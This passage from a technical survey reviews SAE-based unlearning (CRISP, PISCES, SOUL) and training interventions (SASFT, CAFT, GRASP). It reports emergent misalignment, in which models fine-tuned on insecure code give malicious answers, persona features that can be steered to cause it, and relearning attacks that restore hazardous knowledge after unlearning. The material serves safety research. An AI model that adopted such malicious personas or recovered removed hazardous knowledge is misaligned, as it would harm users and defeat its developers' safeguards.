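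This is only a guess, but the other losses may explain much of the improvement. The coherence loss is a likely reason for the better fluency, and matching the residual stream at many layers could explain why the model retained more ordinary biology. A simple control would replace the selected features with random ones and keep the rest of CRISP unchanged. Another would set $F$ aside and keep only the penalty on mean activation. If either worked as well as CRISP, feature selection would be adding little.

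Ashuach and colleagues instead analyse the features CRISP selected. At layer 24 of Llama, these have labels such as viral infections in mammals, the spread of infectious disease, and yellow fever. The labels fit the target, although they describe ordinary infectious-disease medicine more than anything specific to weapons. The labels at layer 14 of Gemma fit less well. Of the ten listed, the paper singles out two as odd, a "flower" feature that also activates on viral genome replication and a "financial crisis" feature that also activates on poisoning and terrorism. Three more have labels about economic inequality, ongoing commitments, and technical codes. CRISP still brought Gemma's biology score close to chance, so either the labels are poor, which is plausible, or CRISP doesn't need features that cleanly match the target.

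### Editing weights through features

One can also use an SAE to change the weights without any training. Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, introduced a method called PISCES that does this in the MLP layers, the parts of a transformer that earlier research linked most closely to stored facts. An MLP layer's output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

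$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_j g_j(x)\, v_j .$$

The input determines the weights $g_j(x)$, and the vectors $v_j$ are rows of a weight matrix. An SAE trained on MLP outputs has learned to break up sums of these vectors, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues applied it to each $v_j$ directly:

1. Project every feature's decoder direction onto the model's vocabulary to see which words it promotes or suppresses. Keep the features whose words mostly concern the target concept, and check them by hand.
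2. Multiply every $v_j$ by the encoder to get its score on each chosen feature. Let $\hat m_i$ be the highest score of any vector on feature $i$, and select the vectors that score at least $\tau \hat m_i$.
3. In each selected vector, replace that score with $-\mu \hat m_i$, decode the result, and write it back into the weight matrix.

This resembles the negative clamp from the previous section, except that PISCES makes the change once, in the weights. The experimenter tunes $\tau$, which sets how many vectors change, and $\mu$, which sets how strongly they change.

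Gur-Arieh and colleagues erased 11 concepts, including golf, guns and uranium, from the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They asked open-ended questions, and another language model graded the answers. To test relearning, they fine-tuned each edited model on text about the concept, after removing passages that answered the test questions, and asked the questions again. If accuracy recovers without those passages, the method probably suppressed the knowledge without removing it. The figures below are percentages of the original model's score.

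| Model | Method | Target accuracy | Similar topics | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 52.1 |
| | ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 85.4 |
| | RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 79.4 |
| | PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 51.5 |
| Llama | MEMIT | 24.5 | 58.7 | 100.8 |
| | ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 103.1 |
| | RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 93.2 |
| | PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 65.4 |

On Llama, PISCES and RMU perform almost the same before relearning. After relearning, RMU's model recovers nearly everything it had unlearned, while PISCES's recovers about two-thirds. On Gemma, MEMIT, which edits individual facts in the weights without an SAE, resists relearning as well as PISCES does. But it badly damages the model, which keeps only 38% of its accuracy on similar topics and about half of its score for following ordinary instructions.

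PISCES depends heavily on whether the dictionary has the right features. Gur-Arieh and colleagues rated how well the selected features matched each concept in Gemma, and better matches correlated with lower accuracy on the target concept after unlearning (a correlation of −0.72 across the 11 concepts). PISCES worked well on golf and baseball, which had clear features, but not on uranium, which lacked them. Unlearning concepts that needed more features also tended to lower MMLU scores more, probably because every edited vector adds some reconstruction error.

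### Relearning after CRISP

Ashuach and colleagues ran no relearning test on CRISP and left its robustness to extraction as an open question. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) ran such a test in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, applying CRISP and RMU to 18 concepts in the chat versions of the same two models. Two of the three researchers had also worked on PISCES, so the comparison isn't disinterested, but they tried 144 settings for each method and tuned both in the same way. Their selection score measures target accuracy relative to the original model's, so an unmodified model scores zero.

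| Multiple-choice accuracy on the target concept | Gemma, CRISP | Gemma, RMU | Llama, CRISP | Llama, RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 73.3% | 73.3% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| After unlearning | 32.9% | 43.4% | 36.9% | 22.8% |
| After relearning | 55% | 56% | 76% | 70% |

The relearning step took only two passes through a small set of paragraphs that didn't contain the answers. On Llama, CRISP's model regained about 82% of the accuracy it had lost, and RMU's about 77%. On Gemma, the shares were about 55% and 42%. The feature penalty therefore gave no more protection against relearning than RMU did. This makes sense because CRISP's loss falls whenever the features' activations fall, and LoRA adds a small correction to the original weights without changing them.

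The results before relearning are also less favourable to CRISP than those in its own paper. RMU did better on Llama on all the main multiple-choice measures, while CRISP did better on Gemma but caused slightly more damage to similar topics. The fluency gap nearly disappeared, with the two methods scoring within 0.03 of each other on a two-point scale for general instructions. This test is easier than continuing sentences about the unlearned topic, but Suslik and colleagues had also included coherence when they tuned both methods.

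Open-ended questions revealed more side effects than multiple-choice ones. After CRISP, Gemma answered 2.1% of open-ended questions about the target concept, down from 52.3%, but its accuracy on similar topics also fell from 81.9% to 41.9%. In the multiple-choice version, accuracy on similar topics fell from 89.2% to 70.9%. RMU did comparable damage. Some of the damage may come from the retain text, since Suslik and colleagues used general Wikipedia sentences, whereas the original CRISP experiments used harmless text from the same field as the target. When the target is Harry Potter, the contrast with general text would pick out features for all of fantasy fiction.

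The format of the questions mattered even more for PISCES. On eight of the concepts, it reduced Llama's open-ended accuracy to 5.3%, but the model still answered 51.5% of multiple-choice questions correctly. PISCES selects features by the words they promote, so it may mainly stop the model from writing the answer. CRISP selects features by the text that activates them, and the model scored 38.3% on the same multiple-choice questions after CRISP was applied. But this difference depends on how CRISP is tuned. When Suslik and colleagues tuned it for open-ended questions instead, the model's multiple-choice accuracy rose to 61.0%, while its accuracy after RMU stayed near 24%.

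Suslik and colleagues think relearning is easy partly because these methods leave the token embeddings unchanged. The embedding of a word like "Hogwarts" carries information about Harry Potter before the first layer runs. Their method, EMBER, splits the embedding matrix into shared directions and subtracts those that belong to the concept. Adding it to CRISP lowered accuracy after relearning from 55% to 42% on Gemma and from 76% to 52% on Llama. The best result on Llama, 35% after relearning, came from combining EMBER with a training-free edit of the MLP weights, and neither part uses an SAE.

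The study also tested SAEs on the embeddings. A large published SAE had usable features for only four of eight concepts. For Harry Potter, it had features for themes such as magic, while matrix factorisation had found a cluster of character names. SAEs trained on the embeddings covered more concepts but still erased much less than matrix factorisation. An embedding matrix is an unusual place to use an SAE because it provides only one training example per token in the vocabulary. Even so, the strongest resistance to relearning in this study came from interpretable directions that no SAE had found.

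### Forgetting a robot's mistake

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models*, applied a feature penalty to models that control robots. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. Such models sometimes close the gripper without grasping the object, then move to the destination as if they were carrying it. Lee and colleagues call this state hallucination, and their method, SOUL, aims to make the model unlearn it.

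They sorted recorded attempts into clean successes, failures with hallucination and other failures. They then computed SAE activations separately for regions of the image, such as the gripper or the target object. Five region-feature pairs that were most specific to hallucination became the forget set $F$, and five associated with clean success became the retain set $R$. Writing $a_i$ for a feature's mean activation over its region, they trained LoRA corrections on

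$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{hallucinated}}\Big[\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{i \in F} a_i^2\Big] - \lambda_r\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{clean}}\Big[\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i \in R} a_i\Big].$$

SOUL squares the activations, so the slope of its penalty shrinks as a feature approaches zero, whereas the slope of CRISP's penalty stays the same until the feature turns off. The two methods differ more in their second term. CRISP's keeps the residual stream close to its original value on retain text, while SOUL's pushes success features to activate more and more strongly, with no reference model to limit the change.

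In simulation, the share of attempts with a hallucination fell from 70% to 44% for the model OpenVLA and from 40% to 22.9% for the model π0.5. Clean successes rose from 16% to 52% for OpenVLA and from 39% to 52.4% for π0.5. Across 50 attempts with a physical robot arm, clean successes rose by an average of 20 percentage points.

Unlike the CRISP paper, this one ablates the retain term. Without it, hallucinations averaged 36.8% instead of 33.5%, and clean successes 48.3% instead of 52.2%. The original models averaged 55.0% and 27.5%, so the penalty on five features produced most of the improvement. The choice of features also mattered, since hallucinations averaged 39.9% when a cruder score was used to pick the forget set. Lee and colleagues didn't test random features, though. The result also transfers only loosely to knowledge in a language model, because it concerns a robot's behaviour.

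The comparison with other methods is limited. The only unlearning baseline was gradient ascent, which trains the model to make its recorded actions on failed attempts less likely, and it reduced clean success rates to 0% and 3.8%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the clean successes would have been a much more natural baseline, since SOUL already needs those recordings. On the physical robot, Lee and colleagues applied SOUL after fine-tuning each model for its task, so their experiments don't show whether the correction would survive further fine-tuning.

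## Penalising language features during supervised fine-tuning

CRISP and SOUL use feature penalties to correct a model that has already learned something unwanted. A similar penalty can also be used during ordinary fine-tuning to prevent a fault that the training examples don't address directly. *Sparse Autoencoder-guided Supervised Finetuning to Mitigate Unexpected Code-Switching in LLMs* (Deng, Wan and colleagues, 2025) introduced SASFT to stop multilingual models from switching into a language the user didn't ask for, such as Chinese in the middle of a Thai answer. In all 30 comparisons, SASFT reduced these switches more than a direct penalty on the unwanted language's tokens did, though sometimes only barely. It had little effect on other abilities on average, but some individual scores fell a lot.

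### The feature rises before the switch

Deng and colleagues collected responses in which five open models had unexpectedly switched to Chinese. These switches were most common in Thai and Arabic responses. They then averaged the pre-activation of a Chinese-specific SAE feature at each position leading up to the first Chinese token. In all five models, this average rose before the switch and was high on the last token before Chinese began.

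To test whether the feature helps cause the switch, they subtracted its decoder direction from the residual stream on that last token, at the model's final layer:

$$h' = h - \lambda d.$$

Fewer responses switched to Chinese as $\lambda$ increased. Subtracting an English feature's direction made little difference. The reverse test used 100 responses that contained no Chinese. Adding the Chinese direction at a randomly chosen token made models switch to Chinese, while adding the English direction mostly didn't.

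These tests are good evidence that the direction controls which language comes next, but they don't explain why the model drifts towards Chinese. The output of the final layer goes straight to the step that scores every possible next token, so subtracting a Chinese direction there is close to lowering the scores of Chinese tokens directly. Deng and colleagues also found that the subtraction had to be large to work well. They attribute this to language features in earlier layers, which an edit at the final layer doesn't change. They also wanted a method that changes the model itself.

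### Finding a language's features

SASFT chooses features with a monolinguality score from *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), an earlier paper that Deng also led. Take text in $K$ languages, and let $\bar a_i^{\,j}$ be feature $i$'s mean activation on text in language $j$. Its score for language $\ell$ is

$$\nu_i^{\ell} = \bar a_i^{\,\ell} - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq \ell} \bar a_i^{\,j}.$$

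SASFT scores each feature in a layer by taking its average activation on one language and subtracting its average across the other languages. It then ranks the features by this score and takes the top few. A feature that averages 12 on Chinese and 0.3 across the other languages scores 11.7, while one that averages 15 on every language scores zero.

Because the score is a difference, it favours features with large activations. A feature that averages 40 on Chinese and 25 elsewhere would score 15 and outrank the much cleaner feature above, though CRISP's ratio test would remove it. Averaging over the other languages can also hide a strong response to one of them. A feature that responds to Chinese characters, which Japanese also uses, might average 12 on Chinese, 10 on Japanese and zero on eight other languages, and it would still score 10.9.

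In practice, larger SAEs don't seem to split the top language features into many narrow ones. Deng and colleagues compared the top Chinese and Korean features from six SAEs for Gemma 2, which had about 16,000 or 65,000 features and different levels of sparsity. Across seven layers, the cosine similarity between the features' decoder directions was typically above 0.85. Features that had been split wouldn't usually match so closely. However, the SASFT penalty uses the encoder row, so this is only indirect evidence that the penalty would be equally stable across SAEs.

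### A penalty with a threshold for each language

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example responses with the cross-entropy loss, which is low when the model assigns a high probability to each correct next token. SASFT adds a second term. For an unwanted language $\ell$ with chosen features $F_\ell$, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reduce}} = \mathbb{E}_{j \neq \ell}\; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \mathcal{D}_j} \Big[\sum_{i \in F_\ell} \text{ReLU}\big(z_i(h) - \alpha_{ij}\big)\Big], \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{cross-entropy}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{reduce}}.$$

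$\mathcal{D}_j$ is the set of residual-stream vectors from training text in language $j$, and $z_i(h)$ is the feature's pre-activation. Deng and colleagues set the threshold $\alpha_{ij}$ to the feature's average pre-activation on text in language $j$, which they estimate beforehand. The loss excludes training text in language $\ell$, so the model can still learn to write good Chinese from Chinese examples.

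Suppose Chinese is the unwanted language and the model is processing one token of a Thai response. Two Chinese features are on the list. The first has an average pre-activation of −4.0 on Thai text and a pre-activation of −1.5 on this token, so it contributes ReLU(−1.5 + 4.0) = 2.5 to the penalty. The second averages −1.0 and is at −2.0 on this token, which is below its average, so it contributes nothing. With $\lambda$ = 0.0005, the value Deng and colleagues chose for three of their five models, the total penalty of 2.5 adds 0.00125 to the loss on this token.

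Both pre-activations are negative, so a penalty on activations would be zero on this token, as would a penalty on pre-activations with a threshold of zero. Neither penalty would give the model a signal until the feature's pre-activation rose above zero, and by then a language switch might be close.

Separate thresholds also help with related languages. The hypothetical feature for Chinese characters is normally high on Japanese text, so a threshold of zero would penalise nearly every Japanese token. A threshold set for Japanese would penalise only unusually high values.

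Using a feature's average value as the threshold only roughly identifies unusual values. If the values are spread evenly around the average, about half of all ordinary tokens exceed the threshold when training starts. SASFT therefore also pushes the feature down on many tokens where a language switch is unlikely. Deng and colleagues suggest that thresholds set for each token might work better.

The threshold experiments used Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 1.7B, a small model from Alibaba. In 11 of 12 comparisons, average thresholds reduced language switching more than zero thresholds did, and the other comparison was a tie. In one Gemma run with the zero threshold, 0.90% of responses switched to Russian, compared with 0.57% after ordinary fine-tuning. It isn't clear why a penalty on Russian features would increase Russian output. If the cause is chance variation between training runs, some of the smaller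 gaps between methods could also be due to chance.

Strengthening the features of the intended language during fine-tuning worked less well than suppressing those of the unwanted language. In Gemma 2 2B, Arabic responses switched into Chinese 1.14% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning, 1.31% when training strengthened the Arabic features, and 0.61% when it suppressed the Chinese ones.

### The experiments

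Deng and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen3 1.7B and 8B. They treated Chinese, Russian and Korean in turn as the unwanted language, with one training set of about 210,000 examples and another of about 110,000 for each, which gives 30 comparisons. Nearly all the examples were in English or the unwanted language, with about 1,000 in each of the other main languages.

The models were then tested on prompts in languages that were rare in training. The test for slips into Chinese used 3,446 prompts in Arabic, Thai and Vietnamese, with eight responses sampled for each (27,568 in all). This setup makes switching more likely than it would be with balanced data, so it is useful for comparing methods but is a poor guide to how often users would see the problem.

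A program counted a response as a slip if it contained even one character from the wrong writing system, such as a Chinese character in a Thai response. This count is objective and easy to compute, but it misses Thai responses that slip into English.

SASFT's main setup penalised the top two features in each of the last two layers, so it needed only four encoder rows from the SAEs. Each row is a linear detector for a language, and the penalty uses pre-activations, so computing it doesn't involve the SAE's sparsity rule. Using several layers or several features generally worked better than using one, and a single-layer penalty tended to be less effective when applied to earlier layers.

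The baselines were ordinary fine-tuning and two ways of discouraging slips without an SAE:

- **GRPO with a language reward.** GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a reinforcement learning method that samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Here the score was the percentage of words in the right language. Deng and colleagues applied it after ordinary fine-tuning, with 10,000 prompts and eight responses to each.
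- **A token penalty.** This adds $\beta$ times the total probability that the model assigns to tokens of the unwanted language, averaged over the positions in a response. Like SASFT, it applies only to training examples in other languages.

### Results against the baselines

SASFT cut slips by more than half in 23 of the 30 comparisons with ordinary fine-tuning. The table shows the percentage of responses with slips in six of these comparisons, chosen to include SASFT's strongest and weakest results.

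| Model and unwanted language | Training examples | Ordinary fine-tuning | GRPO | Token penalty | SASFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, Korean | 210,000 | 3.45 | 3.44 | 1.18 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 2 9B, Chinese | 210,000 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Korean | 210,000 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, Korean | 210,000 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3 8B, Chinese | 210,000 | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
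| Qwen3 8B, Russian | 110,000 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

For Gemma 2 2B and Korean, ordinary fine-tuning left about 1,120 slips in 32,448 responses. The token penalty reduced that to about 380 and SASFT to about 240. The token penalty therefore achieved most of the improvement without an SAE, but SASFT left over a third fewer slips than the token penalty did.

For Qwen3 8B and Chinese, the corresponding numbers are about 265, 193 and 182. The difference of 11 slips between SASFT and the token penalty could easily be due to chance. The evidence for SASFT comes from the full set of 30 comparisons. It beat the token penalty in all of them, which would be very unlikely if the two methods were equally good, and in about half of them it left at most half as many slips.

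GRPO did slightly better than SASFT in two comparisons in the table above, Llama with Korean and Qwen3 8B with Russian, although Deng and colleagues write that SASFT consistently outperforms it. Four of the percentage reductions they print for GRPO on Qwen3 8B don't match the ratios beside them. For Chinese with the larger training set, a fall from 0.96% to 0.70% is a reduction of 27%, but the paper gives 14%. For Korean with the smaller set, a fall from 0.25% to 0.12% is a reduction of 52%, but the paper gives 20%. If the ratios are right, GRPO did better on this model than the percentages suggest. Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a report on SAEs for Alibaba's models, reprints the same figures with the same mismatches, so it isn't an independent replication.

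### Why the baselines may be weaker

Some simple algebra suggests why a token penalty might do less than SASFT. Write $p_v$ for the probability of an unwanted token $v$ and $P$ for the total probability of all such tokens. Cross-entropy already pushes down the score of every wrong token, with a gradient equal to $p_v$. The token penalty adds

$$\beta\, p_v (1 - P).$$

When $P$ is small, this is almost exactly $\beta p_v$. So if both losses average over tokens in the same way, the penalty multiplies an existing push by about $1 + \beta$. Where Chinese tokens have a total probability of 0.001, the push remains tiny unless $\beta$ is very large. SASFT's penalty has the same slope whenever a feature is above its threshold, however unlikely a Chinese token is. It can therefore train the model against early signs of drift, on which the token penalty has almost no effect.

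Deng and colleagues didn't test this explanation. They describe a search over values of SASFT's $\lambda$ but not over $\beta$, so a better-tuned token penalty might narrow the gap.

GRPO has a different problem with rare failures. If a model slips into another language in 0.74% of responses, only about 6% of groups of eight responses contain a slip, and the rest provide no training signal about switching. But rarity can't fully explain GRPO's poor results. In the first version of the paper, which used private training data, Qwen3 1.7B slipped into Chinese in 37.44% of responses after ordinary fine-tuning, so nearly every group would have contained a slip. Yet the rate was 38.24% after GRPO, compared with 10.83% after SASFT. The GRPO training was probably too short or too gentle, in which case these experiments are weak evidence of what reinforcement learning could do here.

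### What happened to other abilities

Deng and colleagues conclude that SASFT maintains or improves performance on multilingual benchmarks, and that any losses are usually within one or two points. They compared it with ordinary fine-tuning on knowledge, coding, translation, common sense, logic, instruction following and mathematics. They used five models and six training sets, for a total of 210 comparisons.

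SASFT scored higher in 115 of these, lower in 92, and the same in three. The average score rose by about 0.2 points, so there's no sign of a general decline. Most of the losses were two points or less, but 22 were larger.

Translation had the worst results, with 19 losses and 10 gains. The largest loss was for Gemma 2 9B with the larger Russian training set. Its score on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 30.51 to 22.93. The other six scores also fell. Slips into Russian dropped from 0.12% to 0.01% of responses, or from about 33 to about 3 out of 27,568. Few developers would accept that loss in translation quality to prevent about 30 slips. The token penalty left the same model's BLEU score at 30.67 but removed almost none of the slips. Qwen3 8B lost about four BLEU points with each of the Korean training sets.

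SASFT might be especially likely to harm translation, which requires a model to handle two languages at once, because it suppresses one language's features while the model is working in another. But individual scores also change a lot for other reasons. GRPO lowered Llama's coding score by 13 points with one Korean training set, and SASFT raised Qwen3 8B's common-sense score by more than 8 points with another. Neither change has an obvious connection to language switching. Without repeated training runs, it's hard to tell which of the larger losses SASFT caused. The averages support using SASFT, but a developer would need to test each trained model and be ready to reject one like the Russian Gemma.

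### Why language suits a penalty

Language is an unusually good target for this kind of penalty. Representing which language it is writing in is very useful to a model, and SAEs seem to find that information reliably. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), from a separate group, found interpretable language-specific features, mostly in middle and late layers. These features could identify a text's language about as well as fastText, a standard language-identification tool. The earlier work that introduced the monolinguality score found that ablating one language's features mostly did not affect performance in other languages.

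Good uses of the feature are also easy to separate from bad ones because each training example has a known language. SASFT can leave Chinese features alone in Chinese text and penalise them elsewhere. This fails only when a response should mix languages, for instance when a Thai speaker asks how to write a phrase in Chinese. Deng and colleagues chose test prompts whose answers shouldn't contain the unwanted language, so their switching results don't cover such requests. Other faults lack such a label. Qwen Team found that features for endless repetition are also active when a model repeats a question on request, and for that problem used steered examples in reinforcement learning instead of a feature penalty.

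SASFT also has an easier goal than unlearning. Suppressing hazardous knowledge isn't enough if an attacker can restore it with a little fine-tuning, as happened with CRISP. SASFT only needs to make unwanted Chinese rarer in normal use while leaving the model able to write Chinese when asked.

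## Removing feature directions from the forward pass during fine-tuning

A feature penalty discourages a model from using an unwanted concept during training, but the model can still use it. In 2025, Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which instead removes the concept's direction from the residual stream while the model trains, so the model has to learn its task without it. A prominent test case is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, also gives malicious answers to unrelated questions. CAFT prevented far more of this misalignment when it removed directions found by principal component analysis (PCA), a simpler technique, than when it removed SAE features. In later comparisons, methods that need neither PCA nor SAEs did even better.

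### How the projection works

Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, describe the procedure, which they used as a baseline for a method of their own:

1. Fine-tune the model in the ordinary way. Run the original and the fine-tuned model on the same text, and record how their residual streams differ at a few layers.
2. Break these differences into candidate directions, using either SAE features or principal components.
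3. Have a person or another model read the passages on which each candidate is most active, and pick out the candidates that represent the undesired concept.
4. Go back to the original model and fine-tune it again, projecting the chosen directions out of the residual stream at every training step.
5. Remove the projection and use the model as normal.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a collection of vectors varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. Here it gives a short, ranked list of the main changes that fine-tuning made to the residual stream. PCA doesn't need a dictionary, so it can find changes that no SAE feature represents. But one component may mix several concepts, for example when fine-tuning strengthens two of them together. SAE features are usually narrower, so removing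 one should have fewer side effects, provided the dictionary contains the concept.

Let the columns of $Q$ be unit vectors at right angles to each other that span the chosen directions at one layer. (SAE decoder directions usually overlap, so one has to convert them into such a set first.) At every token, CAFT replaces $h$ with

$$h' = h - QQ^{\top} h.$$

In the toy example from the opening section, $h = (2, 1)$ and feature 1's decoder direction is (0.8, 0.6). The vector extends 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2 units along that direction, so projecting out the direction leaves (2, 1) − 2.2 × (0.8, 0.6) = (0.24, −0.32). Subtracting only feature 1's contribution removed 2.0 units and left (0.4, −0.2). The projection also removes the other 0.2 units, whether they came from another feature or from the reconstruction error. It also applies to tokens where the feature is inactive, because it doesn't use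 the SAE's encoder.

The projection also changes what the model learns. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $h'$, then by the chain rule the gradient with respect to $h$ is

$$\nabla_h \mathcal{L} = g - QQ^{\top} g,$$

which has no component along the removed directions. For $g = (1, 0)$, the layers before the projection receive (0.36, −0.48), which is at right angles to (0.8, 0.6). Gradient descent therefore has no reason to make those layers write more of the concept, and the next layer can't learn to respond to it. If a model could fit the training data either by learning the task or by leaning on the concept, only learning the task still lowers the loss.

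Removing the chosen directions doesn't guarantee the intended result, because the same information may also lie along other directions, and a later layer may be able to recompute it from other tokens. CAFT therefore applies the projection at several layers (three in the configuration that Riché and colleagues followed). When the projection is removed, the original model's use of the concept returns. This is deliberate, since the aim is to stop fine-tuning from building on the concept, not to make the model forget it.

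### Training data that fits more than one rule

*Steering Fine Tuning with Targeted Concept Ablation*, the earlier workshop version of CAFT, used SAE features on two tasks in which several rules fit the training data equally well. Ordinary fine-tuning gives no control over which of these rules a model learns, and the rules give different answers only on new data.

One task involved gender bias. If every nurse in the training sentences were "she" and every doctor "he", a model that predicts gender from the rest of the sentence would give the same answers as one that predicts it from the job. Their answers would differ only on sentences that break the pattern, such as one about a male nurse. Ablating gender features during training should make it harder for the model to learn to predict gender from the job.

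The other was a multiple-choice task in which the model had to answer the intended question and ignore a distracting one. If the same letter answered both questions throughout training, a model could get a perfect score by answering only the distracting one. The experimenter ablated features for the distracting question's subject.

The method succeeded in 13 of 17 cases, significantly more often than random ablations did. Removing any direction disturbs training, and that disturbance alone might have shifted the model towards the other rule, so the comparison with random ablations supports the claim that the features' content mattered. But both tasks favour the method, because the experimenter knows beforehand which concept is unwanted and can easily recognise it in the passages that activate a feature. Emergent misalignment is harder because it isn't obvious which concept to look for.

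### Emergent misalignment and persona features

Betley, Tan and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that contained a security vulnerability, and the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. The effect disappeared when they kept the insecure code but framed the requests as educational. So the code alone doesn't explain the effect, and the model seems to learn something about the kind of character who would write insecure code without disclosing it.

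Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for that character inside GPT-4o. The team, at OpenAI, trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the model's middle layer, using text from its pre-training. They then searched it in stages:

1. They ran GPT-4o on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning it on bad advice, and took the 1,000 features whose average activation rose most.
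2. They added each feature's decoder direction to the original model's residual stream and checked whether its answers became misaligned.
3. They adjusted the strength for each promising feature so that no more than 10% of answers were incoherent, and kept the ten features with the largest effect.

The strongest of the ten, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, is active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreak prompts that ask the model to play a persona. Several others concern sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice. Adding these directions made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting them from misaligned models suppressed the misalignment, which is good evidence that they help cause it.

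Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters during pre-training, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the ones who would give it. This lowers the training loss, but the model also acquires those characters' other habits.

The toxic persona feature could also serve as a warning. Its activation rose when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared when between 25% and 75% of the data was bad, depending on the subject.

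Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Steering with a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and brought misaligned models almost back to normal. They also found that fine-tuning suppresses features for safety and for the model's identity as an assistant. CAFT has no obvious way to prevent this suppression. Projecting out the direction for a villain persona stops training from strengthening that direction, but training can still weaken the safety and assistant features.

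### SAE features against principal components

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) give results for both kinds of CAFT in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, using a 32-billion-parameter coding model fine-tuned on insecure code. They appear to have taken the CAFT figures from the original paper without rerunning the method, so small gaps between their method and CAFT may come from differences in set-up. The misalignment test consists of eight general questions, each asked 100 times, with incoherent answers discarded. Task performance is measured by how often the model writes insecure code, as it was trained to do, on 1,000 new prompts. Before fine-tuning, the model writes insecure code on 39.9% of them.

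| Method | Misaligned answers | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT with SAE features | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| CAFT with principal components | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| GRASP | 0.0% | 92.3% |

Most developers would prefer PCA directions to SAE features, because PCA directions removed 88% of the misalignment and SAE features removed only 40%. SAE features preserved task performance slightly better. They kept 88% of the improvement from ordinary fine-tuning, measured from the model's score of 39.9% before fine-tuning, while PCA directions kept 83%.

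One plausible reason is that PCA starts from the change that fine-tuning made. An SAE divides the same change among features learned from general text, and Wang and colleagues needed ten features to describe the misaligned characters in GPT-4o. If CAFT removes only some of these features, the rest can still produce the persona. The smaller dictionaries available for open models may also lack the best features. Neither explanation has direct experimental support.

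The low starting rate is also a reason for some caution. If 4.0% of answers are misaligned after ordinary fine-tuning, CAFT prevents about 13 misaligned answers in 800 with SAE features and about 28 with PCA. When Gilligan-Lee and colleagues included incoherent answers, the misalignment rate after ordinary fine-tuning was 59.1%, but they don't give this figure for CAFT.

### How much judgement the selection needs

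Someone still has to decide which directions are bad. Riché and colleagues automated this decision for PCA. They considered five components at each of three layers and gave a language model the 20 most strongly activating passages at each end of each component. The model described the pattern and rated its relevance to the undesired concept from 0 to 100, and they ablated the component if either end scored at least 70. A person could also do this in about a day, since it requires at most 30 descriptions based on 600 short passages. An SAE can produce far more candidates, so choosing among them depends more on automatic screening like Wang and colleagues'.

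Reading the passages helps only if the reader knows what kind of concept to look for. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues point out that emergent misalignment came as a surprise, and that fine-tuning may produce other side effects nobody has identified. They also argue that ablating a concept goes too far, because a model may need to represent a hacker's intentions to do a security task well. They say training should prevent only new reliance on the concept.

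Their alternative, GRASP, needs no labels. It fine-tunes a model once with LoRA and finds the single strongest component of each weight change, which consists of a direction $v$ that the layer reads and a direction $u$ that it writes. It then discards this model and fine-tunes again from the start. At each step, it takes the gradient $G$ of each weight matrix and removes the part that would rebuild the same component:

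$$G \leftarrow G - (u^{\top} G v)\, u v^{\top}.$$

The forward pass stays intact, so the model can use everything it had already learned about the concept.

This works if the strongest component of the weight change is the unwanted one. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue that this holds when the task is varied and the side effect is the same in every example, because the task is then spread over many weaker components. The assumption seems reasonable for insecure code, which covers many kinds of vulnerability. It would probably fail for a task such as always answering in French, where the strongest component might well be the intended switch to French.

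Evidence is mixed on whether ablation harms task performance. On insecure code, CAFT lowered task performance by 7 to 9 points and GRASP by less than 2. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter chat model on subtly bad medical advice and tested a version of CAFT that ablates directions found by GRASP. This version lowered misalignment from 2.7% to 1.3%, while GRASP lowered it to 0.5%. But the CAFT version scored 2.85 out of 5 for following the training specification on medical questions, compared with 2.28 for both ordinary fine-tuning and GRASP.

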